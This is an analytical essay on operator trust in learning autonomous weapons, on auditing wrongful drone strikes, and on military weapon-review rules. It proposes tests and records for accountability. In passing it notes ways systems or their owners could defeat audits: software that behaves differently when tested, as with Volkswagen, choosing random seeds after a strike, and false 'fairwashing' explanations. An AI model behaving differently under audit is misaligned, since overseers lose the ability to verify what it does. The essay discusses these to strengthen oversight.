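*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later research still builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is a behavior. For example, an operator with four seconds to decide may rely on a drone without trusting it much.

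Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much use it where they shouldn't, and those who trust it too little reject a system that works. Lee and See add that trust should have good resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and that it should be specific to the function and the moment. If a drone attacks 1 in 1,000 farm vehicles at noon and 1 in 20 at dusk, an officer who expects about 1 in 100 at both times has trust with poor resolution, and will be too cautious at noon and too bold at dusk.

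The hardest requirement for a learning weapon is specificity over time, meaning that operators' trust changes as the weapon's capability changes. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew's trust had presumably suited the system while it worked, but they did not intervene when it failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

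People base their trust in automation on its performance, on how it works, and on the purpose its designers had in mind. Trust based on several of these can be quite stable, which is normally an advantage. After an update to Drone B, its purpose is the same and the way it works looks the same to the operator, but its performance may have changed. The operator can then keep trusting it to a degree that is no longer justified. Lee and See also report that when a machine's capability changes, some people's trust changes a great deal while other people's hardly changes. A single briefing about an update may therefore affect operators very differently.

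### The Patriot strikes of 2003

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles struck friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made these failures worse.

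These two accidents are the best evidence that reliance on automation can kill people in a real war, since no experiment can reproduce the danger those crews faced. If a unit's routine favours the automatic setting, an operator can rely on the weapon without ever judging its accuracy, and the officers who set the routine share responsibility for the result. But two accidents cannot show how often crews were right or wrong to rely on the system. They also cannot show how learning affects the risk, because the weapon involved had not changed its own rules.

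### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured how much people relied on a robot's advice in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before choosing to fire a missile or withdraw.

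In the first experiment, 135 university students changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 adults recruited online in the United States did so in 67.3 per cent. The students changed their decisions about killing in 61.9 per cent of such cases, and the online group in 66.7 per cent. The students' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. In the online group, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

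Whether changing an answer was foolish depends on what the participants could know. Suppose an operator is right 72 per cent of the time and the machine is right with probability b. If their errors are independent and they disagree about a question with two possible answers, the chance that the operator is right is

0.72(1 − b) / [0.72(1 − b) + 0.28b].

If the machine's advice is random (b is 0.5), an operator who disagrees with it is still right 72 per cent of the time. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, an operator who disagrees with it is right only 22 per cent of the time and should change the answer. The sensible policy is therefore to follow whichever is more accurate, but nobody had told the participants how accurate the robot was. The online participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given that belief, deferring to the robot was reasonable,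 but they had no good evidence for the belief.

The results apply only loosely to combat. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to create uncertainty and say that it does not resemble real military procedures. A drone operator can look at a possible target again, whereas participants had only their memory of a symbol. The experiments also did not include a human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that people defer more to machines than to other people.

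### Nine countries and two kinds of adviser

Horowitz and Kahn did include a human adviser. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

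They changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This rate is not directly comparable with the much higher figures from Holbrook and colleagues, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed. If people almost never changed their answer after agreement, the rate after disagreement would be about 46 per cent. The 23 per cent figure also includes both good and bad changes, so it measures how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

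People changed their answers most often for a human analyst described as having extensive testing and training. When the adviser was described as still in training, they followed the algorithm more than the human. People therefore defer to confident human advisers as well as to machines, and they might still defer if an experienced sergeant replaced the drone's display.

The chance of changing an answer after advice from the algorithm was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most. A short course on AI might therefore make operators rely on it more, but the survey did not test this, because it compared different people and did not train anyone.

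### Experiments with soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the low-level personnel who would identify aircraft. Other researchers have begun to check this by comparing 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public (Defense One, 2026). One hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make military personnel more inclined to trust faulty advice. Cadets are a more relevant sample than the public, but a survey cannot reproduce those pressures.

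The most relevant study so far is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It tested a close replica of a real AI military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, meaning people rejected the system's advice too readily. This aversion was greatest when an attack threatened high collateral damage. A simulation study for the Australian Army Research Centre similarly found that people working with an AI system may give its data no weight.

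These findings seem to contradict those of Holbrook and colleagues, but the participants and tasks were different. Military personnel can weigh the machine's advice against their training and experience, while Holbrook's participants had only an uncertain memory of a symbol. Like these findings, Holbrook's results suggest that people resist a machine more when they can see that civilians may die, since participants were less willing to abandon a civilian identification than an enemy one.

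That caution may fail in the farm vehicle case. If Drone B labels a tractor standing alone under trees as a tank, the operator sees no civilians on the display and has no particular reason to hesitate. Aversion to AI can also lead to deaths, for example if an officer ignores a correct warning that a vehicle is civilian. Soldiers who distrust AI in general are not necessarily better at noticing when it is wrong.

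### An operator trained on last month's version

None of these experiments changed the machine after people had learned how to work with it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that most research on trust in automation concerns autopilots and industrial robots that follow set rules, and that fewer studies cover systems that use machine learning.

Suppose Drone B asks an operator to confirm every target. Each week the drones fly over 100 farm vehicles in the open and 100 under trees. In July, the current version mistakes 5 of those in the open for tanks and 1 of those under trees. The operator's instructor teaches her to examine targets in the open carefully and to accept the others, since time is short. She catches nine out of ten mistakes where she looks carefully and none elsewhere. By August, after four updates, the mistakes have moved:

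| Version | Mistakes in the open | Mistakes under trees | Expected wrongful attacks if she checks only the open |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 5 | 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| August | 1 | 4 | 0.1 + 4 = 4.1 |

The August recogniser makes 5 mistakes where the July one made 6, so it would pass a release test that counted all farm vehicles together. Yet wrongful attacks nearly triple, because the operator, who is well trained and following her instructions, is still looking for the July recogniser's mistakes.

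If somebody tells her the weakness has moved, and she examines the targets under trees instead, the expected number falls to 1.4. If she has time to examine everything, it falls to 0.5. So the army needs to test each version of Drone B with operators trained to the same level as real operators, as well as testing the recogniser alone.

Outdated beliefs can also make an operator too cautious. An operator who remembers the July version may keep rejecting real tanks in the open, so the army loses much of what it gained from retraining. With Drone C, nobody could write a note to correct her beliefs.

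### When a commander relies on a test certificate

Trust alone carries little legal weight. McFarland observes in *Reconciling trust and control* that regulatory discussions almost never raise the idea of relying on trust, and focus instead on whether people can make these systems behave in specific ways. A commander who says "I trusted the drone" will have to explain what that trust was based on.

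Suppose a commander launches drones running version 31 over farmland in July, and the certificate covers that version in those conditions. The commander can reasonably rely on the certificate, since nobody expects a commander to repeat thousands of trials. If a drone then bombs a tractor, the commander has probably made an honest mistake. But this is true only if the certificate reported few wrongful attacks. If it reported 5 per 100 farm vehicles, a commander who ignored that warning may have been reckless.

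Now suppose the drones carry version 35 and nobody has told the commander. The commander does not know about the risk and so is not reckless. But the state may have failed to take feasible precautions, because whoever loaded the new version could have sent a message.

It is harder to judge a commander who knows that the recogniser changes every week but doesn't ask whether the certificate is still valid. If dozens of earlier updates had all passed later tests, relying on a week-old certificate may be careless but is probably not reckless. If the commander knew that several updates had made the drone more dangerous, the case for recklessness is much stronger. It is stronger still, despite the certificate, if the commander has read two reports of bombed tractors since the last update and launches over farms anyway.

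A certificate is a reasonable basis for launching Drone C only if it covers what the drone might learn, for example because a tested, frozen copy of its software can block the drone's attacks.

An operator who confirms targets might press the button without looking, which is careless. Another might look, think the vehicle is a tractor, and press the button anyway because the drone gave it a score of 0.81. The second operator knew of the danger, so a charge of recklessness is easier to imagine. However, most participants in Holbrook's experiments gave way when the robot disagreed with them, which complicates that judgement. This doesn't excuse the operator, but it means the army could have foreseen the error. An army that relies on operators to stop bad attacks should have evidence that they do.

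In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks said that in modern Western militaries the person who deploys an autonomous weapon will be responsible for its failures, so armed forces have good reason not to use one they don't really trust. This may accurately describe the chain of command, but a criminal conviction would depend on which certificates, notes and warnings reached that person.

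### Displays, warnings and retraining

The simplest remedy is to show the operator the drone's score, but operators can easily misread it as a probability. A score of 0.81 means an 81 per cent chance that the object is a tank only if about 81 of every 100 objects with that score are tanks, which depends on the software version and on what is on the ground. Suppose a drone flags 90 per cent of tanks and 1 per cent of tractors. Where there are 200 tractors for every tank, it flags 2 tractors for every 0.9 tanks, so about 31 per cent of its targets are tanks. An operator who knew both rates but not the mix of vehicles would still trust the drone far too much.

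General warnings do not seem to be enough. Holbrook's robot told participants that it was fallible and that the final decision was theirs, and most still deferred to it. Every participant heard the warning, so the experiments cannot show whether it helped a little. General reassurance had a small effect in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, where describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by only about 1.7 percentage points. The difference was larger among people who had made no mistakes in the practice rounds, who changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time for a tested algorithm and 16 per cent for one still in testing. Operators who know their own accuracy might therefore make better use of test results, although these people may simply have been more attentive.

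In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations changed behaviour by reducing aversion to the algorithm. Whether that improves safety depends on which advice people then accept. If explanations lead officers to accept 20 per cent more good advice and 20 per cent more bad advice, officers rely on the algorithm more but are no better at judging when to rely on it.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar interventions reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. But their own participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its answer, so asking operators to decide first is probably not enough by itself. Requiring a second person to look at the picture whenever the operator's answer differs from the drone's might help more, if there is time.

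Retraining operators after updates looks like the best remedy for Drone B, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained soldiers on one version of a weapon and tested them on the next. The army would already have suitable training material from engineers' comparisons of two versions on recent footage. An operator's old beliefs are most likely to be wrong about the pictures for which the two versions give different results. Thirty minutes a week with those pictures would take each operator 26 hours a year. An urgent update might allow time only for a note that the drone now makes more mistakes under trees.

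Danks recommends telling users where a system works and where it probably won't, and warns that AI systems are often poor at recognising which situation they are in. Operators can easily follow a limit such as "daylight only, and not during harvest", but they can hardly apply one such as "not where vehicles differ from the training data", because they have never seen that data. Where a limiter can enforce the limit, the army does not have to rely on operators to remember it.

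All of this requires somebody to carry information between engineers and operators. CSET recommends sharing performance metrics with the experts who keep testing a system, documenting system flaws and user mistakes, and appointing a responsible AI officer in military units. Such an officer could make sure the note about trees reached the night shift and record who received it. The proposals are sensible, but CSET bases them on existing accident reporting in the armed forces, not on trials with weapons that learn from use.

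### Asking operators for a number

An army could use a simple test to find out whether its operators know a weapon or only trust it. Before each mission, operators would write down how many of every 100 farm vehicles they expect the current version to mistake for tanks, both in the open and under trees. The army would then compare their answers with the latest test results. If operators answer 1 in 100 under trees when the tests found 4, their training is out of date, even if they feel confident.

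Operators who answer well might still decide badly, so the army would also need an experiment with a mid-course update. It could train 300 operators on one version of Drone B, with feedback, and then switch them to a new version that makes different mistakes. A third of them would be told nothing, a third would receive a short note about the change, and a third would practise on the pictures where the two versions differ. All of them would then confirm or reject targets under time pressure. If 1 in 50 targets were a farm vehicle and each operator judged 200 targets, each group would see farm vehicles 400 times. Farm vehicles should stay rare, because operators who see one in every second picture will become more suspicious than they would be in the field.

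The researchers would count wrongly approved farm vehicles separately from wrongly rejected tanks. If the note or the practice reduced wrong approvals without increasing wrong rejections, commanders would have a good reason to rely on trained operators as a safeguard after updates. If neither made any difference, the army could not count an operator's confirmation as a precaution until it found training that worked.

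## Whether an audit can establish what the weapon did and why

After a strike on a tractor, an investigator may have to decide whether the operator ignored a clear picture, the recogniser had changed since she was trained, or somebody had loaded the wrong software. The investigator needs to know which version of the recogniser was running, what input it received, what it did, and why it gave the tractor such a high score. Good records can show which version was running and what it did, even for Drone C, but even the best records may leave the reason for the score uncertain.

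### The records behind one strike

Suppose a drone has bombed a tractor parked under trees and returned to base. To reconstruct the strike, the investigator would need these records:

| Record | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The one released file | Every weekly file, and a log of which one flew | The weights at the moment of the strike |
| Training data | The original pictures and labels | Each week's pictures and labels | Also every frame it learned from in use, in order, with the label its software chose |
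| Sensor input | The frame the recogniser scored | The same | The same |
| Random seeds | Those used in training | Those for each weekly training run | Those for each update in flight |
| Limiter actions | Every check and its result | The same | The same, and any updates it rejected |
| Operator inputs | Orders, settings and confirmations | The same | The same, and whether learning was on |

With Drone A, the investigator checks that the file on the drone matches the one in the archive, runs the frame through the recogniser and compares the result with the logged score. The frame has to be the one the recogniser originally scored, because the operator may have seen a compressed copy, and a small difference in the picture could move a score of 0.81 below the threshold of 0.8.

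Drone B needs the same check and a reliable log of which version flew. Without the log, the investigator could run the frame through all fifty-two versions, but if eight of them score the tractor above 0.8, the test won't show which one was on the drone. The official release list may not identify it either, because units sometimes load something else. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem with American voting machines. Many jurisdictions require certified software, but polling places have often run updated, uncertified versions because of pressure to add functions or fix bugs. A front-line unit waiting for a recogniser that can spot tanks covered in tyres would be under even more pressure to load uncertified software.

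With Drone C, the recogniser that scored the tractor may exist only in the drone's memory, and the next update will overwrite it. If nobody saved its weights, the investigator must replay every update in order from the factory version. If the log is missing even one update, the replay can give the wrong result. In the earlier example of five equal updates, it would end at 0.76 instead of 0.81. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the recogniser had not identified the tractor as a target, and would then suspect the operator or the bomb release.

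Chance can also prevent an exact replay, because learning software often picks at random which saved frames to train on. Kroll and colleagues recommend deriving all such choices from a seed, a short recorded number from which the software calculates every later "random" number. Anyone who knows the seed can repeat the run. But the army has to fix the seed before the flight, or somebody could try thousands of seeds after the strike until one produced a recogniser that would not have targeted the tractor.

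Saving the weights is much simpler. At four bytes per weight, a recogniser with 5 million weights takes up 20 megabytes. If Drone C updates once a minute and saves every version, a forty-minute flight produces 800 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The fleet of 500, with each drone flying once a day, would produce 400 gigabytes a day. So if a Drone C lands safely and nobody can say which version of the recogniser it used, the army has probably failed to keep a record it could easily have kept.

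The other records show whether anything besides the recogniser contributed to the attack. If Drone C carried a frozen copy of the original recogniser as a limiter, that copy should have blocked the attack. If the log contains a low score from the copy, followed a moment later by a release command, the limiter failed. If there is no score from the copy, somebody may have switched the limiter off. The log should also include the picture displayed to the operator and how long after it appeared the operator pressed the button.

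### Why publishing the code would not help much

After such a strike, people may well demand that the army publish its software. Kroll and colleagues, who write mainly about civilian decisions such as tax audits and visas, argue that publishing code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability.

Publishing the source code is not sufficient, because a machine-learning system's code contains the learning method, while the decision rule comes from the data. The toy recogniser's code consists of the formula for the score and the one-line rule for adjusting the weights, and neither changed when the drone began to bomb tractors. Publication also doesn't prove that the published program is the one that ran. If a system learns after every decision, anything its owner discloses is immediately out of date. Publishing the weights would reveal more, but the enemy could use them to design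 better camouflage.

Cryptography can show that the army applied a fixed rule without revealing the rule, so publishing code is often unnecessary. One tool is the cryptographic commitment, a digital version of a sealed envelope. The army uses a public formula to turn the recogniser's file and a secret key into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can work out the file from the string, or find a different file and key that produce the same string. The army could print the string for version 31 in a newspaper on 1 July. If a judge later orders the army to hand over the file and key, the judge can recalculate the string and detect a change in even one weight.

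A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kroll and colleagues give the example of two millionaires at lunch who agree that the richer one should pay. They can find out who is richer without either disclosing how much they have. For the tractor, the army would make separate commitments to the recogniser, the camera frame and the score. It could then prove that this recogniser, applied to this frame, gives this score. An outside body could check the proof without seeing the weights or the picture. If the commitment to the recogniser is the same for a thousand attacks, the outside body also knows that the army used the same recogniser every time.

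The army could still cheat by committing to a frame from another flight, unless the camera digitally signs each frame as it records it. It could also destroy the opening key, but Kroll and colleagues point out that this would at least be visible, and that an oversight body could punish it and assume the worst about the missing file.

### What a proof shows about a learned rule

These tools establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the same recorded rule applied in every case. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently applied rule may still be a bad one. A recogniser that scores every tractor at 0.99 would pass. An army can also seal a learned rule and apply it faithfully without anyone understanding it, whereas people can at least read a hand-written rule before they approve it.

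Some newer proofs also cover performance. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a method for proving to an auditor that a language model with secret weights reaches a claimed score on given texts, without revealing anything else about the weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes certificates for properties such as accuracy or fairness on a given test dataset. An army could prove that its secret recogniser classifies as targets at most 1 of an auditor's 3,000 pictures of tractors. This proof would have the usual limits of a test. The army should also commit to the recogniser before the auditor chooses the pictures, so that it can't train the recogniser on them.

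Proving how the army trained the recogniser is harder. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is because training takes a long time, carries information from one step to the next and often involves chance. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove that each update used the committed data and weights, and combine the proofs into one certificate. It suggests starting with models in which only a small added part learns, which would suit a Drone C that can change only its last few hundred weights. The method in *ZKPROV* (2025) proves which dataset a model was trained on, but not how it was trained.

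Such proofs could be useful for Drone B, because its training data are hard to establish afterwards. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that tests on a finished model cannot reliably confirm or refute that its training included a particular record. So if the army denies having trained version 35 on a batch of mislabelled tractors, testing version 35 won't reliably show whether it did. A proof that ties version 35 to a dataset the army sealed before release could show this, once somebody opened the dataset. But the proof would not show whether the labels were right.

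### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor with query access can submit pictures and read the scores, but cannot look inside the recogniser. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) compares the simplest use of query access to a policeman looking for badly parked cars. The auditor needs a precise rule, for instance that no tractor may score above 0.8. One tractor at 0.81 proves a violation, but finding none proves much less, because nobody can try every picture. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, and an auditor may have only a few hundred queries. Testing 300 tractors without a mistake supports only a claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 100, by the formula for clean trials.

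An auditor can also use the answers to build a copy of the system to study. For the toy recogniser, the copy can be exact. The formula ln(p / (1 − p)) turns a score p back into z. If the auditor can set the inputs directly, the query (0, 0, 0) reveals b, and the queries (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) then reveal the three weights. A copy of a real recogniser would only be approximate. Le Merrer and colleagues, analysing French law, expect such copies to have little value as evidence. A military court might disagree, but a defence lawyer could always argue that the copy makes mistakes the original doesn't.

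Kroll and colleagues consider testing from outside the weakest way to check software, partly because it often fails to show what caused a change in the output. The software may also behave differently during the audit, and they cite Volkswagen, which designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. An earlier commitment would help against one form of cheating, swapping in different software for the audit, because the auditor could check that the recogniser under test is the one the army sealed in July.

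An auditor who has the parameters can run millions of pictures through the recogniser, compare two versions weight by weight, and use a solver to search for tractor-like inputs that score above 0.8. An auditor who also has the training data can look for the cause of the mistake. Analysts may have labelled 200 tractors under trees as tanks, or the training set may have contained hardly any tractors. The auditor could correct the labels, retrain the recogniser with the same seed and see whether the tractor's score falls.

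That is close to a real experiment on the cause. It is feasible for Drones A and B, but for Drone C it requires the full record of what the drone learned from. If an army saves only Drone C's weights, it can show what the drone did but not how it came to do it.

### Why the tractor scored 0.81

Even with complete access, there may be several correct explanations for a strike. In the toy recogniser, the tracks add 2 to the tractor's total, the loader arm adds 0.75 and the trees add 1.7. Subtracting 3 leaves 1.45, which gives the score of 0.81. Without the tracks the score would have been 0.37, without the trees 0.44, and without the arm 0.67. So the strike would not have happened if any one of the three had been absent.

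Comparing the updated version with the factory version explains the attack more clearly. The factory version would have spared the tractor, and the update changed only the weight for trees. A court needs this comparison to decide whether the army should have tested the update. A list of the most important features could mislead the court because it would put the tracks first, even though their weight had not changed.

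Explanation methods for real recognisers often produce a heat map of the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered most. Courts have reason to be cautious about these maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced trained weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still drew much the same map, so those maps could hardly have shown what the network had learned. Other methods passed the test, which shows that their maps depend on the weights but doesn't establish that they identify the true cause. An investigator should at least repeat this check with the method and recogniser in the case.

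An explanation can also be deliberately false. Le Merrer and colleagues describe a check for "fairwashing", in which an organisation gives an innocent reason for a discriminatory decision. The auditor submits two inputs that differ only in the feature that supposedly played no part. If the decisions differ, the explanation is false. If the army claimed that the trees had nothing to do with the strike, the auditor could show the recogniser the same tractor under trees (0.81) and in the open (0.44). With a real recogniser, photographing the tractor in both places would be better than editing out the trees, because the recogniser might react to traces of the editing.

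The test results, the training labels and a comparison of the two versions are often enough for a court to judge whether the army took proper precautions.

### Burnt drones and lost radio links

An enemy may shoot the drone down, and a weapon that explodes on its target usually destroys its own memory. Losing the memory is less of a problem for Drones A and B, because the army has the recogniser in its archive, so the drone only has to transmit its version number, the frame and a few lines about the limiter and the operator.

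Drone C would also have to transmit its weights. Sending all 20 megabytes over a link that carries 1 million bits a second would take 160 seconds, longer than the minute between updates. If only 500 weights can learn, the drone can send their 2,000 bytes in less than a fiftieth of a second. So if engineers limit how much of the recogniser can learn, they also make Drone C easier to audit. Sending only a commitment to the weights would take even less time, but nobody could recover the weights from it if the file were lost.

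Jamming can block even a short message. The army could program the drone to attack only after the base confirms that it has the record, but then every attack would depend on the radio, and the army would lose one of the main advantages of an autonomous weapon. A recorder that survives a crash would avoid this dependence, although it adds weight and could fall into enemy hands. The army would have to encrypt the data, and somebody would have to recover the recorder from the battlefield.

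### Military secrets and trade secrets

Armies have good reasons to keep their recognisers and footage secret, but research on secret surveillance suggests they could still prove some things to outsiders. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions, prove in zero knowledge that their behaviour is consistent, and jointly calculate overall statistics. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes records that nobody can back-date and that the public can audit even when the rules are secret. An army could similarly publish how many civilian vehicles its drones hit each month and prove that the figure matches its sealed records.

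The comparison is imperfect. A judge, a police force and a company are separate institutions, so one of them would find it hard to falsify the whole record alone, but the unit that flies the drone, the engineers and the investigators may all belong to the same army. The proof also depends on people entering accurate information. If somebody recorded a burnt tractor as a tank, it would count as a tank in every later statistic.

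*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) warns that a military using a private company's model may be unable to reconstruct why the model gave or refused an output, and that the company can change the model through updates. The paper proposes a state-controlled log of the model, version, prompts, rules triggered, human interventions and outcomes. It also proposes that the state be able to keep an old version or return to it.

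Their paper is a conceptual argument without data, and it mostly concerns software that supports commanders. But its point about control seems to apply to Drone B too. If a company trains the recogniser and treats the training data as a trade secret, even the army's own investigators cannot check it for mislabelled tractors. The army can demand access much more easily before it signs the contract than after a strike.

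### Investigators inside the chain of command

*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* quotes an official account of how the American military handles alleged violations of the law of war. Reports go through the chain of command, and Defense Department lawyers advise on investigations and on what action to take. The department's lawyers also review weapons before purchase. An investigation of Drone B could therefore examine a release that the investigator's colleagues or superiors had approved.

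Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, would call this self-assessment. They model their audits on financial auditing, in which an independent outsider checks an organisation against published criteria and reports whether it meets them. Their possible safeguards against conflicts of interest include having the government choose the auditor and making auditors liable for false assurances. Having the government choose would do little to prevent a conflict of interest when the auditor is examining the government's own army.

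They also distinguish between auditors who test a system themselves and auditors who check evidence from the organisation's own testers. Checking evidence is more efficient and keeps auditors from judging their own work. But direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, which seems the greater danger in an army under pressure to clear its drones for flight.

An army could use an inspector who reports to parliament, or a security-cleared expert from an allied country. Neither would be perfectly independent. The ally, for example, may fly the same drone. Military investigators can usually reach the wreckage and classified files sooner. It may be best for them to collect the evidence, while someone outside the chain of command holds the commitments and has the power to repeat the reconstruction.

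### The Pentagon's rule of September 2026

A new American rule, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), covers part of this record-keeping. It took effect on 8 September. (Department of War is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026.) Software teams that use AI must record the models, versions and "significant datasets used to generate or test software", and this record becomes part of a package of evidence about the software. The rule also requires a verifiable history of how teams built each program, and performance checks on AI systems before and during use.

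For Drone B, these records could help establish which versions existed and how engineers tested them. But the paragraph on models and datasets belongs to a section about using AI to develop software, which mostly concerns code that AI tools write. It isn't clear whether a new set of weights counts as AI-generated software, or whether the footage used to train it counts as a dataset used to generate software. The glossary does not define "significant", so a team might leave out a small batch of mislabelled tractors.

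The rule excludes early research and prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use. An experimental drone sent to the front would come under the rule, but records of its earlier training may not exist. Parts of the department can also request exceptions. The paragraph doesn't mention the camera frames, limiter actions or operator inputs that someone would need to investigate a particular strike.

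Another provision requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. If this covers changes to weights, Drone C could not comply, because it applies each update before anyone has seen it. If it covers only ordinary code, it would oddly require approval when a programmer uses AI to alter one line of the targeting software, but not when Drone C changes its whole targeting rule.

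### Staged strikes with known causes

No armed force appears to have published a test of whether its investigators can find out why a learning weapon made a mistake. Such a test could be run on a range, where a team would stage 60 wrongful attacks with dummy bombs for each type of drone. Each attack would have one of five causes, kept secret from the investigators: mislabelled pictures, unapproved software, a disabled limiter, a faulty camera or an operator who ignored a warning. The team would also destroy some of the drones, jam others and falsify a few logs. Investigators would then try to name the cause of each attack using only the records that the armed force normally keeps.

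An investigator who guessed would be right about 12 times in 60. If investigators were right 55 times for Drone B and 20 times for Drone C, Drone C's records would be only slightly useful and far too poor for a trial. The army could then repeat the exercise with Drone C's weights and updates saved, to see whether better records bring its result up to Drone B's. Outside auditors could investigate the same cases with different levels of access, which would show how many more they get wrong when they can only submit pictures.

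Explanation methods need their own test. Engineers could train some recognisers to rely heavily on trees, others on tracks and others on neither, then ask analysts to work out which is which. Some analysts would get heat maps, and others would photograph the same vehicles in different places and compare the recognisers' scores. If the analysts with heat maps did no better than the others, courts would have little reason to rely on the maps.

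## Whether armed forces carry out the tests and reviews

After a strike, an investigator can use only the records, test results and reviews that the military produced beforehand. Whether a military produces them depends on its rules, its staff and the time its leaders allow. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where congressional auditors can question the Pentagon about its AI projects and publish the answers.

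### How many states review their weapons

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, which requires them to review new weapons. When the ICRC published its guide in 2006, only six states had given it their review rules: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States, which reviews weapons although it never joined the Protocol. France and Britain had told the ICRC that they carried out reviews but had not shared their instructions. Other states, including Germany, have since set up procedures. The number of states that review weapons could be much higher than the number known, because states don't have to disclose their reviews or the results.

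Britain has published a booklet on how its reviews work but does not publish the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the procedure has ever stopped a retrained recogniser. An army could keep the details secret and still publish how many versions it released in a year, how many it retested and how many it rejected.

Britain seems to rely more on rules and senior officers, and Australia more on its lawyers. The Ministry of Defence issued Britain's rules for military AI, JSP 936, in November 2024, and they apply throughout a system's life. The ministry has also put senior officers in charge of responsible AI, and they report on their own progress in its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Australia's guide calls for legal reviews of AI weapons throughout their service, which Buchan thinks is more than the law requires. An investigator looking into Drone B could question a senior officer under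 the British arrangement, or read a series of dated legal opinions under the Australian one. Outsiders can't tell from either arrangement how often anyone retests a weapon.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Its central requirement, quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), is that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before the department fields an autonomous weapon, testers must check that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Most autonomous weapons also need a legal review and two approvals from senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. Guns that defend ships and bases against incoming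 missiles are among the weapons exempt from the senior approvals. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals but not the legal review.

If the weapon's operating state changes, it must undergo more testing to confirm that its safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service, in its summary of the policy, gives machine learning as one possible cause of such a change. The senior officials must also approve a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those they approved.

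If the research service is right about what the rule means, Drone C would need retesting after every update, so it could hardly learn in flight. Engineers might read the rule more narrowly, because they often use "state" to mean a mode such as searching, tracking or attacking. When the toy recogniser's weight for trees rises from 0.2 to 1.7, the drone chooses different targets but still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order.

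The senior approvals don't apply to weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, so they would probably not cover a Drone C that waits for a soldier's confirmation. The Red Cross recommendation has the same gap. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating and that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For a learning weapon, a definition based on whether the recogniser changes would be at least as useful as one based on who triggers the attack.

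### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the memorandum gives the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews of the directive after that. It also gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. These methods could matter more than the directive's wording, because they might specify how many trials a retrained recogniser needs.

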